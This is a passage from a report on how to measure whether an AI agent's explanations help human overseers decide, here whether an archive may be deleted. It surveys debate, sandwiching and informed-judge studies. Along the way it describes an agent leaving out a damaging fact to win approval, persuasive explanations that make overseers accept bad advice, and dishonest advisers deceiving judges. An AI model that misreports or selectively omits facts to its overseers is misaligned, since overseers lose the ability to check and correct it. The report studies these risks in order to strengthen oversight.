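*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives a mathematical version of full access. It describes each case by how strongly it shows certain features, and examines whether a person's feedback determines how good every case is. If the person can translate the AI's internal concepts and so understand each case as the AI does, no ambiguity remains. If they correctly understand only some cases, the ambiguity disappears exactly when the features of every other case are a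 weighted sum of the features of cases they understand. For example, if an overseer understands archives needed for audits and archives needed for contracts, their judgements would determine the value of an archive needed for both, provided the total harm is the sum of the two harms.

In *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026) try to model the score a rater would give if "most fully informed". They call this extrapolated volition, and their ideal is what the rater would do if she were as smart as the AI. They measure the value of a piece of information by how much it improves the resulting decision, minus its price. But the rater has to estimate that value and may lack the facts to do so. In one of their examples, an event has a 10% chance of happening, a true fact raises the rater's estimate to 40%, and further context lowers it to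 20%. A rater who pays for the apparent improvement pays more for the first fact alone than for both together, so the seller has a reason to leave out the context.

The archive agent could face the same incentive. If it reports the clean year-long search but omits the logging fault, approval appears to be worth 10 − 110/17, or about +3.5, compared with 0 for refusal. If it also reports the fault, the overseer refuses, as they would have anyway, so the explanation appears to have added nothing.

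To correct this, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh let the rater obtain information about the information on offer, and then information about that. Their market version keeps everything the rater has bought available for the final decision. They show why this matters with the example of a diner choosing between raw legumes, boiled legumes and rice. The diner learns that legumes are toxic and that rice is unhealthy. If the diner also learns that boiling removes the toxins, but can use that fact only to decide which other facts to buy, they eat the rice, even though the boiled legumes would have been the best choice.

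One proposed way to train an AI is to ask copies of the same model in turn to add information until a copy predicts that adding more would earn no reward. The rater then scores each contribution using everything the copies have revealed. In theory, the first copy gives information that no later copy can earn reward by undermining, and the others add nothing.

Even so, this may not produce the fully informed decision. In Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's counterexample, one fact correctly favours changing the decision, a second rebuts it at little cost, and a third that answers the rebuttal costs 100. The right decision is worth only 1 more than the wrong one, so defending the first fact costs too much and it never comes out. Handing over everything the AI knows would not be optimal either, because there would be far too much to convey. They offer proofs and a working server, not results from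 human raters, so for now the proposal is more useful for defining the target than for finding out what an informed overseer would decide.

### A specification to write before collecting data

The evaluator should write the definition down before seeing any overseer's decision, since it would otherwise be easy to choose the one that flatters the explanation. For the archive test, the specification could be as short as this:

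1. The overseer must approve or refuse the deletion at the time of the query, and has no other options.
2. The facts are everything in the agent's record of what it read, ran and wrote, everything the overseer already knew, and the 20% base rate of harm. Facts stay on the list even if they are hard to explain.
3. A second reference decision, reported separately, uses every true fact, including any that neither the agent nor the overseer knew.
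4. A safe deletion is worth +10, a harmful one −100 and a refusal 0, even if the overseer would have chosen other figures.
5. The informed overseer combines the evidence correctly and has as much time as that takes. Any change in their goals that the facts do not require is ignored.
6. The agent under test has no part in setting the reference decision.
7. A case has no reference decision if the chance of harm is within half a percentage point of 1 in 11, or if informed judges remain divided. The evaluator reports the number of such cases and leaves them out of the score.

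## Building the reference decision in practice

A specification defines the reference decision, but the evaluator still has to obtain one for each test case. In the archive example this takes only arithmetic, because the example gives the number of safe and harmful archives that pass each search. Nobody knows those figures for a real archive, so someone usually has to weigh the evidence. The evaluator can get that judgement in five ways, which differ a lot in cost and in the kind of error they introduce.

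### Give one group the file and another the explanation

In the simplest design, the evaluator splits the overseers at random into two groups. One group reads the full record of what the agent read, ran and wrote, while the other reads only the explanation. The first group's decision on each case becomes the reference decision. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in skill and caution, so a consistent difference between their decisions comes from what they read.

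*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used a design like this for reading comprehension. Judges answered questions about short stories they could not read, and saw only arguments from people who had read them, with brief extracts totalling at most about 1.8% of the story per round. The researchers kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and most readers with 45 seconds had got wrong. This gives a very clear standard, but an agent sends a deference query because the case is doubtful, so an evaluator who kept only the archives on which all informed readers agree would leave out many of the cases that matter most.

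Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran similar tests with language models as the judges. They also had the judges answer with the whole article and with no article, which shows how much an explanation could add. Because they scored everyone against existing answers, they could see how often even a fully informed judge was wrong. An evaluator who uses the informed group's answers as the standard can't see these errors. If an informed reader skips the page that mentions an audit, for example, the evaluator will mark down every overseer who correctly refused.

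The informed group should not see the agent's recommendation, because it could bias their decisions towards the agent's. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of human judges who could see output from an AI that was usually but not always right, and concludes that it is hard to give such judges meaningful help.

Most of the effort goes into reading. If a file takes two hours to read and an explanation takes five minutes, a test with 100 cases and three readers per case requires 600 hours for the files and 25 for the explanations.

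### Have the same people decide again

Some mismatches between two groups arise only because one person is more cautious than another. To remove these, the evaluator can have each overseer decide twice, first with the explanation and then, some weeks later, with the whole file and ample time. The political scientists Richard Lau and David Redlawsk used a version of this in mock elections. People voted after seeing some of the information about the candidates, then studied a much fuller account and said whether they would still vote the same way.

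This design needs as much reading as the first and takes weeks longer. Its main weakness is that overseers may remember their first answer and stick to it, which makes the explanation look better than it was. Leaving a long gap and mixing the old cases with new ones both help.

Overseers may also change their minds for reasons unrelated to the file. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies that asked patients about their care at least twice. In 10 of them, at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences. Some changes were associated with health or mood, and others with how well patients understood their prognosis. Only the changes associated with understanding resemble the effect an evaluator wants to measure.

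To separate changes caused by the file from random reversals, the evaluator can show some overseers the original explanation again instead of the file. Suppose overseers change 25% of their decisions when they get the file and 10% when they reread the explanation. The share of decisions that the file should change is higher than the 15-point difference, because random reversals also cancel some of those changes. If this share is *c* and the reversals are independent of whether the file should change a decision, then 0.9*c* + 0.1(1 − *c*) = 0.25, so *c* is about 19%.

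### Use experts as the standard

Reading the file helps only people who can understand it. The chief executive in Tong's example could spend a week with the codebase and still miss the timing fault. In such cases the evaluator can use an expert's decision as the standard and measure how closely a non-expert's decision matches it with the AI's help.

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra (2021) proposed an experiment of this kind called sandwiching. The researcher picks a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another, then tries to find a way for the less capable group to reproduce the more capable group's judgements. For example, people who cannot code might try to train a coding model as well as software engineers could, or people who barely know French might train a translation model.

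*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the method in more detail and tries a simplified version. In the full method, the non-experts may not use any help or written material from the experts, who only judge the results at the end of each round. If the experts gave advice along the way, the result would no longer show what the non-experts could do without them.

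In the trial, participants answered 100 multiple-choice questions with help from a chat assistant and another 100 without it. One task used exam questions from many subjects. The other used questions about a story of roughly 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit that was too short for reading the whole story.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People without help | 57.2% | 48.6% |
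| The model alone, at its best | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

By these figures, the assistant closed about 55% of the gap between unaided people and experts on the exam questions, and about 63% on the stories. But no experts took part. The 90% for the exam questions is an estimate of what a committee of specialists would score, and the 93.5% for the stories comes from readers with no time limit.

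Bowman and colleagues also dropped one of the five participants on each task, because that person beat the model unaided. Keeping the one who scored 84% on the exam questions would have raised the unaided average from 57% to about 63%. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which an overseer would not, but their accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average from the first half of the work to the second. An evaluator who wants to know how far an explanation falls short of expert judgement should have experts decide the same cases.

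Those experts need the case file as well as their training, because even an experienced storage engineer knows very little about this archive without seeing the logs.

Experts' values may also differ from the overseer's. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) deals with this by having the expert judge how closely the result matches what the non-expert user wanted. With archives, an engineer could estimate the chance of harm and the evaluator could apply the company's payoffs to that estimate, so the engineer's dislike of clutter doesn't affect the reference decision.

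Experts can also all make the same mistake. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted that light travels through a medium called the aether despite a lack of evidence. If every storage engineer learned the same wrong rule about when a backup is safe to delete, a standard based on their judgment would count that rule as correct.

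### Estimate informed choices statistically

Political scientists can't inform a whole electorate and hold the election again, so they have estimated how informed voters would choose. In 1996, Larry Bartels used survey data to compare voters who were alike in characteristics such as age and income but differed in political knowledge. He used the choices of the well informed to predict how similar voters would choose if they knew as much. Scott Althaus applied a similar method to opinions on policy. To measure "correct voting" in surveys, Lau and Redlawsk instead worked out which candidate best fit what each voter cared about, then checked whether the voter chose that candidate.

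To apply Bartels's method to archives, the evaluator would record the decisions of several hundred overseers and test how much each knows about storage systems. This takes little work, because nobody has to read a whole file. But people who know more also differ in other ways. Suppose knowledgeable overseers approve 40% of deletions and otherwise similar colleagues approve 60%. The method would attribute the whole difference to knowledge, even if half of it arose because the knowledgeable overseers had once been blamed for an outage. The method also predicts how often a type of person approves, which is little help in deciding whether a particular approval was right.

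Deliberative polls, a method associated with the political scientist James Fishkin, inform people directly. A random sample of people answers a survey, reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts and then answers the survey again. Persuasive participants may sway the final answers, and whoever writes the briefing decides which facts people see. Such a poll takes too long to run for each deference query, but a company could use one to set the payoffs, such as how bad it is to lose a customer's records.

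### How well people predict someone else's choice

Asking a colleague what the overseer would decide with all the facts would take even less work. Medicine has good evidence on predictions like this, because doctors often ask a relative or another surrogate what a patient who can no longer decide would have wanted.

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in imagined situations and surrogates separately predicted their answers. Across 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 paired answers, the surrogates were right 68% of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment preferences with them beforehand. A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found a median accuracy of 71%, with results ranging from 33%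 to 100%. In one of the studies it included, prior discussion was associated with better predictions, so the evidence on discussion is mixed.

High agreement can also hide poor prediction. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, surrogates correctly predicted whether a patient would accept a clot-dissolving drug in 96% of 200 cases. But only five patients would have refused it, and the surrogates identified one of them. Predicting acceptance for every patient would have been correct in 97.5% of cases.

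A simple rule can predict a patient's treatment preferences as accurately as surrogates who know the patient. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, tested a rule based on surveys of the American public. It predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases and surrogates in 78.4%. Both figures are above 68%, probably because the scenarios that suited the rule were easier.

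Colleagues may do better with archives than the surrogates did with patients, because the company has stated the payoffs and the overseer's personal values matter less. But their task is harder in another way, because they have to predict what the overseer would say after learning much more, while the surrogates had to predict what patients said in response to short descriptions.

In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody can fully check a prediction about a patient who has lost the capacity to decide. Even a patient who recovers may not give the answer they would have given before. Earp and colleagues suggest testing prediction methods on people who can still answer. An evaluator can do the same by having overseers decide a sample of cases after reading the whole file, and having the overseers'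 colleagues predict those decisions. The evaluator can then use the colleagues' predictions for the remaining cases only if their predictions for the sample matched the overseers' decisions.

### Wait for outcomes

The evaluator could also wait to see whether anything breaks. This needs no informed judges, but the outcome doesn't always show whether the approval was sound.

If an overseer approves all 85 archives that pass the year-long search, every approval is right on the evidence the agent had, but five still cause harm. If the overseer approves all 90 that pass only the thirty-day search, the policy loses about 2.2 per approval on average, but 80 of the deletions cause no harm. The good policy succeeds 94% of the time and the bad one 89%. The evaluator would need about 450 approvals under each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. At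 one approval per working day, each set would take nearly two years.

Waiting may also be unsafe when the possible harm is serious, as Bowkis and colleagues argue about the release of advanced AI systems. In most fields, later results expose earlier mistakes, but an overoptimistic safety assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. On a smaller scale, if a customer's only copy of a contract is deleted, the company can't restore it after a test shows that the overseer should have kept it.

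Outcomes are more useful as a check on the informed judges. If the judges put the chance of harm at 6% in each of 500 approved cases, about 30 should turn out badly. If 90 do, the judges were too optimistic and the reference decisions based on their estimates are suspect. The evaluator can look for such cases in the company's archives from years ago, if the company kept them.

### Check that the reference decision is stable

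To find out whether informed readers have seen enough, the evaluator can give them the file in instalments and record a decision after each. Once the decision stops changing, further reading is less likely to matter, though a decision can hold for a while and then change again. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, 33% of mistakes came from judges who had stopped after a single round or right after switching answers. The evaluator could let readers stop only after their decision has stayed the same for three more instalments, and have some readers finish the whole file anyway to see how often this rule would have stopped them too early.

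The evaluator should also vary the order of the instalments. Half the readers could learn about the clean search before the logging fault, and the other half could learn about the fault first. Since both groups end up with the same facts, their decisions should be the same too. If 80% of one group approves and only 50% of the other, the readers are giving too much weight to whatever came first or last, and neither figure is a sound reference.

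A vote is not enough to settle a disagreement among informed judges. Suppose ten engineers estimate the chance of harm for one archive. Eight say 5% and two say 15%. Both the majority and the average of 7% favour approval. But if only those two noticed the logging fault, they are right. The evaluator should ask each engineer for reasons, share the reasons with all ten, and have each decide again separately. If they still disagree, the evaluator should report the split and say whether it concerns the facts or how to weigh them.

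Bowman and colleagues found that a confident vote can still be wrong. Combining four people's answers, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 75.4% to 78.0% on the exam questions and from 76.8% to 86.0% on the stories. But when the combined answer to an exam question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. The participants had all used the same assistant, and some had accepted its plausible but false claims, so their errors were probably not independent. The same could happen to engineers who all rely on one faulty log.

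### The noise ceiling

Informed judges sometimes decide differently when they see the same file again after forgetting their first answer. This sets a limit, called the noise ceiling, on the score any overseer can achieve, because the overseer can't match the judges' random errors.

Suppose judges contradict themselves on 10% of retests. Let *e* be the chance that a single reading gives the wrong decision, and assume that *e* is the same for every case and that errors on the two readings are independent. The readings differ if exactly one of them is wrong, so:

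2*e*(1 − *e*) = 0.10

*e* = (1 − √0.8) / 2 ≈ 0.053

Each reading is therefore wrong about 5.3% of the time. An overseer who always made the right decision would agree with a single reading about 94.7% of the time. An overseer who had the whole file but made as many random errors as the judges would agree with one 90% of the time, because that is how often the judges agree with themselves. So 90% is the fairer target for a human overseer.

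Evaluators can use the same error rate, *e*, to correct an overseer's score. If the overseer's errors are independent of the judges', the true share of right decisions is the observed score minus *e*, divided by 1 − 2*e*. An observed score of 85% then corresponds to a true share of about 89%.

Taking the majority of three independent readings cuts the error rate to about 0.8% and raises the ceiling to about 99.2%. This works only if errors are spread evenly across cases. Suppose instead that judges are always right on 80% of cases and effectively toss a coin on the other 20%. They would still contradict themselves on 10% of retests, but they would be wrong on 10% of readings, so the ceiling would be 90%. More readings wouldn't raise it, because the majority would still be right only half the time on the cases where judges are guessing.

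Retests don't detect errors that judges repeat, whether they make the same mistake every time or remember their first answer. These errors lower the true ceiling, as does an uneven spread of errors, so 94.7% is the highest ceiling that a 10% contradiction rate allows. The rate itself is also uncertain in a small test. With 10 contradictions in 100 retests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5.5% to 17.5%, which puts the ceiling between about 97% and 90%.

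The number of retests also matters. With an error rate of 5.3%, about 10% of cases will show a change over two readings, but about 32% will show at least one over seven. This may partly explain why Murali and colleagues found more unstable preferences in studies that questioned patients more often. It can't explain all of the change they found, because at that error rate most people would still look consistent over seven readings.

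### When nobody can take in the whole file

When a file is too long for anyone to read before the decision is due, the evaluator can sometimes divide it among specialists. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) note in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* that even the best experts know only a narrow area. An expert who cannot say which answer is right may still be able to rule one out, and Yin and colleagues show how to estimate accuracy from many such judgements without knowing the correct answers.

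Suppose each archive in a set matters to exactly one of four departments, and the overseer has to name it. For each archive, the evaluator picks one department at random and asks its specialist whether the files matter there. If the specialist says no, that department is one of the three wrong answers, so an overseer who answers wrongly has a 1 in 3 chance of naming it. If overseers name the ruled-out department in 5% of these cases, they are therefore wrong in about 15%.

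This works only if each specialist can judge their part alone. If one specialist knows that a log search found nothing and another knows that the logging was faulty, someone has to combine the two facts, and that person faces a smaller version of the original problem.

The other approach is to test the explanation on cases small enough for people to read in full, and extrapolate to larger ones. Suppose overseers who read only the explanation match the reference decision in 94% of cases with 50-page files, 92% with 200 pages and 90% with 800. Each fourfold increase in length lowers the match rate by two percentage points. A file of 51,200 pages is three more fourfold increases away, so the projected match rate is 84%.

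The projection assumes that explanations fail on huge files for the same reasons as on small ones, and that the failures increase at the same rate. This could be wrong in several ways. Two facts that matter only in combination may be thousands of pages apart, which can't happen in an 800-page file. The agent itself might start to overlook things. Bowkis and colleagues also argue that training an AI on human approval leaves it with the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch, and a very long file has more places for such errors to go unnoticed.

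Bowkis and colleagues discuss a similar problem in training AI systems to do research. Developers can train a system on tasks that people can check and hope that it does equally well on harder ones. But they can't measure its performance on the harder tasks directly, so they have to predict how its behaviour will carry over. An evaluator who extrapolates a score has to make the same kind of prediction.

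The evaluator can test part of the assumption by using the two smaller sizes to predict the result for 800 pages. A correct prediction supports the trend up to 800 pages, but is only weak evidence about files of 50,000 pages. For larger files, the evaluator could build a simulated company with tens of thousands of pages of records and decide in advance which archives its customers and auditors need. The reference decision then follows from the design, so nobody has to read everything, although the simulation will contain only the hazards its designers thought of. Any report of a projected score should also give the length of the longest file that people read in full.

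## Measuring agreement with fully informed judges

Once each case has a reference decision, the evaluator can measure the agreement rate, which is how often overseers who read the explanation make the same decision. This rate alone is weak evidence that the explanation helped, because the overseers might have done just as well by following the AI's advice without reading the reasons. To test this, the evaluator needs a randomised trial with two control groups.

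### The trial

In the archive case, every overseer sees a description of the archive, the 20% base rate of harm and the company's payoffs. The evaluator randomly assigns each overseer to one of three groups. The no-help group gets nothing else. The bare-recommendation group also learns whether the agent favours deleting or keeping the archive. The explanation group gets the same recommendation with the agent's reasons. The difference between the no-help and bare-recommendation groups measures the effect of the recommendation, and the difference between the bare-recommendation and explanation groups measures the added effect of the reasons.

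If the agent's recommendation matches the reference decision in 90% of cases, overseers who accept every recommendation without reading the explanation will score 90%. An evaluator who saw overseers score 40% without help and 90% with the explanation might conclude that the explanation had taught them a great deal, even though accepting the recommendation alone would have raised their scores just as much.

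Some of the recommendations also have to be wrong. If all of them are right, an overseer who accepts them blindly scores 100%, and one who understands the case can't do better. Suppose the reference decision is to delete 60 of 100 archives and keep 40. The agent gets 90 right and wrongly recommends deleting the other 10. Overseers without help refuse every deletion, as the base rate implies they should. The other figures are invented to show what two explanations might do.

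| Group | Matches when the agent is right | Matches when the agent is wrong | Agreement rate | Agreement rate if half the recommendations were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 33% | 100% | 40% | 67% |
| Bare recommendation | 97% | 20% | 89.3% | 58.5% |
| Persuasive explanation | 100% | 0% | 90% | 50% |
| Informative explanation | 95% | 60% | 91.5% | 77.5% |

Both explanations beat the bare recommendation on the overall agreement rate, by 0.7 and 2.2 points. The persuasive one does so by removing the little resistance overseers had to bad advice, while the informative one triples how often they match the fully informed judges when the recommendation is wrong. The evaluator can see this difference only by reporting results separately for correct and wrong recommendations. Both columns are necessary because the no-help group scores 100% on the agent's errors without knowing anything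 about the archives. The evaluator should also include errors in the other direction, such as a recommendation to keep an archive that is safe to delete, so that habitual refusal isn't mistaken for knowledge.

Separate reporting also greatly reduces the number of decisions the trial needs. Each group would have to make about 2,800 independent decisions to have an 80% chance of detecting the 2.2-point difference at the 5% significance level. To detect the difference between 20% and 60% on wrong recommendations, each group needs only about 23 decisions on such cases, which means about 230 decisions per group if one recommendation in ten is wrong.

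The evaluator could save still more effort by making half the recommendations wrong, then weighting the match rates for correct and wrong recommendations at 90% and 10%. But overseers who expect half the recommendations to be wrong will probably read more suspiciously than those who expect one in ten, so the weighted result may be too favourable. Each overseer should also stay in one group, because someone who has read several explanations that mention logging faults will start to wonder about them when they see a bare recommendation.

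### Judges who cannot see the source

Several published experiments described here come close to this design, but none has exactly this design. Many of them test debate, a proposed method of supervising AI systems in which two advisers argue for opposite answers and a less informed judge chooses between them. They usually compare debate with a single adviser who argues for one answer.

In the 2023 reading-comprehension experiment by Michael and colleagues, the human judges lacked only the story, which their human advisers had read. An answer counted as correct if it matched the one the question's writer had marked. Judges got 84% right after a debate and 74% after questioning a single adviser, whom the researchers had told to argue for the wrong answer half the time. The estimated ceiling was 92.5% rather than 100%, because the debaters who had read the stories considered some of the marked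 answers arguable or wrong. No separate group of judges answered without help, but in 91% of debates the judge's starting estimate was close to even. If the score without help is assumed to be 50%, debate closed about 80% of the gap to the ceiling and the single adviser closed about 56%.

Dishonest human advisers deceived the judge 40% of the time. If half the sessions had an honest adviser, the judges' average accuracy of 74% implies that they were right about 88% of the time when the adviser was honest. Judges who behaved the same way with an adviser who was right 90% of the time would score about 85%, less than the 90% they would get by accepting everything the adviser said.

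In 52% of the mistakes with a single adviser, the adviser was dishonest and the judge failed to get the key evidence out of them. An overseer who receives one explanation from one agent has the same difficulty, since nobody else is there to mention the contract or the logging fault. A debate opponent can point out the omission, but in 46% of the mistakes in debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence.

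The comparison was not fully randomised, because the single-adviser sessions started months after the debates and involved a somewhat different group of people. Results also changed when GPT-4 replaced the human advisers. Judges then scored 78% with debate and 80% with a single adviser. They were right more often when the single adviser argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%), because GPT-4 defended false claims badly enough for judges to notice. An evaluator who instructs an agent to recommend the wrong action could get a similarly inflated score for the same reason.

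In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as the advisers on the same kind of task, and debate again beat a single adviser. According to *Confirmation bias*, they also found that judges agreed more with a stronger single adviser, which made the judges less accurate.

Kenton and colleagues extended this work to nine sets of questions, using language models as judges too and scoring them against the datasets' own answers. In one version, the adviser chose which answer to defend. On questions about an article hidden from the judge, the adviser chose correctly 88% of the time, and the judges tended to follow it whether it was right or wrong. Giving the adviser an opponent made judges better at rejecting wrong answers but somewhat worse at accepting right ones. Because the adviser was usually right, overall accuracy on these questions was higher without the opponent, even though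 judges were worse at stopping errors. Overall accuracy alone is therefore a poor basis for choosing between the two arrangements if the aim is to stop errors.

Debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone when the judge was a weaker model but no information was hidden from it. Kenton and colleagues also found that judges did worse when the adviser had chosen the wrong answer itself than when it had been assigned one, probably because advisers' own mistakes fall on harder questions. These mistakes are therefore the more realistic test of an explanation, but they take longer to collect.

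### When the judge knows that the AI is usually right

Judges have no reason to trust an adviser in advance if it is wrong half the time. An overseer at a company will usually have a reason to trust the adviser. So did the participants in both studies in *Confirmation bias*, who knew that the AI was usually right.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They lacked the specialist knowledge and could consult only a chat model, whose direct answers were right on three of the four questions. They scored 55% against an answer key before the chat and 71% after it, but would have scored 75% by adopting the model's direct answers.

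Half of these people first read arguments the model had written for both answers. They scored 73% and the others scored 69%, a difference that was not statistically significant. They did better than the others on questions where the model's direct answer was wrong, but the researchers had not planned that comparison. Explanations that include the case against the agent's own recommendation may therefore be worth testing separately.

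The second study gave people far more time and better sources. Each of 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions on similar subjects, spending about 20 minutes per question on web research. All of them saw GPT-4's reasoning and its answers, which were right 75% of the time by a standard that experts had checked. A random half also got a list of points to look up, which GPT-4 had written. The list didn't help, as those who had it scored 73% and the rest scored 74%. Experts later judged that only about 40% of the suggested points were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

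Ten other people did the same research with no AI help and also scored 73% overall. Two of them, at about 90% and 88%, beat all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, while another two scored 50% and 58%. The group is too small to show that the AI's answers were useless, and the researchers did not assign people to it at random. Still, without this comparison, the 74% would have looked like a success for AI assistance.

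On average, research made people more confident in the AI's answer even when that answer was wrong. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for and favour information that supports what they already believe. They suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims, whether or not it settled the question. An archive overseer could do the same by opening the log, seeing that it is empty, and approving the deletion without asking whether the logging system was working. Paying people $15 for each correct answer did not remove the effect.

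The trial's no-help group could have this problem too, since overseers may infer the agent's recommendation from the way it asks. "May I delete this archive?" implies that the agent recommends deletion. The evaluator should give this group a neutral question, such as "Should this archive be deleted or kept?"

Recording each overseer's estimate before they see the recommendation also shows how far the recommendation moves them. In the first study, the odds people gave to the AI's answer typically rose about 4.5-fold when it was right and 2.2-fold when it was wrong. The chat therefore gave them some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but they still moved a long way towards wrong answers.

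The researchers also re-examined the data of Bowman and colleagues, whose participants scored higher with the model's help than either they or the model did alone. On the exam questions, participants were less likely to be right if they had more than one exchange with the model. This suggests that some of them answered from memory when they could and otherwise accepted the model's answer. An archive overseer who remembers a few contracts and accepts the agent's recommendations on the rest could likewise outperform the agent without evaluating any of its reasons. A bare-recommendation group would reveal this, because its members can use their memories in the same way.

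### Judges who see everything but are less capable

An overseer can have all the information and still be unable to assess it, like a chief executive who cannot read code. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied this problem in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using weaker language models to judge the work of stronger ones. The judges saw both the task and the proposed answer. Correctness was a matter of fact, since a program had to pass its tests and a solution to a visual logic puzzle had to match the hidden one exactly.

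In one of their conditions, the judge saw the answer with no argument for it, which is close to a bare recommendation. The comparison isn't exact, because a judge can check a program line by line but has nothing to check in the word "delete". In other conditions, the stronger model defended its answer, either alone or with a critic, a second model that said whether it agreed and why.

Judges who accepted nearly everything would have scored well on plain accuracy, so the researchers used macro-F1 instead. The F1 for accepted answers is the harmonic mean of the share of accepted answers that are right and the share of right answers that the judge accepts. The F1 for rejected answers is calculated the same way, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. If 90% of answers are right, a judge who accepts them all has an accuracy of 90%. But that judge's F1 is 0.95 for accepted answers and 0 for rejected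 ones, so the macro-F1 is only 0.47.

Adding a critic to a one-sided defence raised scores on this measure by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings and made no difference in the other two. Where it helped, judges endorsed fewer wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before. One-sided defence had made judges more likely to agree with the answer whether or not it was right, and evaluators should worry about this effect when an agent explains its own proposal. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement rather than later rounds of argument.

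In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also did less of their own checking when they had a critic. In one of these pairings, judges had checked the answer themselves in 67% to 82% of their correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Five pairings are too few for a general rule, but they suggest that an evaluator should look at whether overseers still check the facts after they receive an explanation or second opinion.

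*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared debate with a more cooperative method, in which two advisers who disagree look for the specific point that causes their disagreement, and each may adopt the other's answer. The judges were small language models that lacked the knowledge to answer expert-level multiple-choice questions. The researchers scored the judges against the benchmarks' answers and kept only the 620 questions on which exactly one of the two advisers was right at the start.

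Judges scored 19.6% without help, 49.2% after a debate, 57.0% after reading independent arguments from both advisers, and 62.1% after the cooperative discussion. In each case, one of the two advisers was right, so choosing between them by coin toss would have scored 50%, about the same as debate. Always following the adviser with the better record would have scored 64.6%, higher than any of the methods, although a judge might not know which adviser that was.

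The cooperative method's gain also came almost entirely from the advisers. They reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and one of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, then adopted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes reasonably honest advisers, and that two advisers can agree on a wrong answer. The method may help get right answers, but an overseer who behaved like this judge would have shown no sign of understanding the case.

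### Correcting people's mistaken beliefs

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) returned to human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The judges were members of the public who lacked expertise in ten scientific and technological subjects, such as supersonic aircraft. The researchers did not withhold any text from them. About half started with a false general belief about the subject, for instance that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read a short debate between two copies of a capable AI model, and chose again. The researchers marked a choice correct if they had classed that statement as true. Each judge read only one debate, so one debate could not affect their judgement of another.

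Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, a statistically significant change. With a single AI adviser, which argued for the false statement half the time, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. These results are good evidence that the debates moved people toward the truth more often than away from it.

The result is weaker evidence that people ended up well informed. The starting score was below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of the rise could have come from people who gave up a false belief and then guessed. The percentages correspond to 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the single-adviser group. With 92 people, the debate group's final score of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. The 9-point difference between the groups' final scores could also be due to chance (95% confidence interval about −6 to +24 points).

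Results for language-model judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. A small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72% to 48%. In another test, Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a true or a false belief about the subject. After the debates, accuracy went from 91% to 93% with the true belief and from 13% to 8% with the false one. The debates mostly reinforced whatever the judge already believed, which an average over both conditions would have hidden. An evaluator who substitutes language models for human overseers should therefore check a sample of the results with people.

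The table compares several of these results with the score a judge would have got by always following the adviser.

| Test | No help | Always following the adviser | With the help tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues: one human adviser | About 50% | 50% | 74% |
| *Confirmation bias*: chat with an AI | 55% | 75% | 71% |
| *Confirmation bias*: AI answer, then web research | 73% (ten people) | 75% | 74% |
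| Jiang and colleagues: advisers who cooperate | 20% | 65% (the better adviser) | 62% |
| Carro and colleagues: one AI adviser | 51% | 50% | 49% |

Only the judges with a human adviser clearly beat this simple policy, and their adviser was wrong so often that the policy was no better than guessing. None of the experiments with people included a group that saw only the AI's answer. The middle column is a calculated substitute for that group's results, which could differ because overseers don't accept every recommendation given without an explanation.

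### Luck, deference and persuasion

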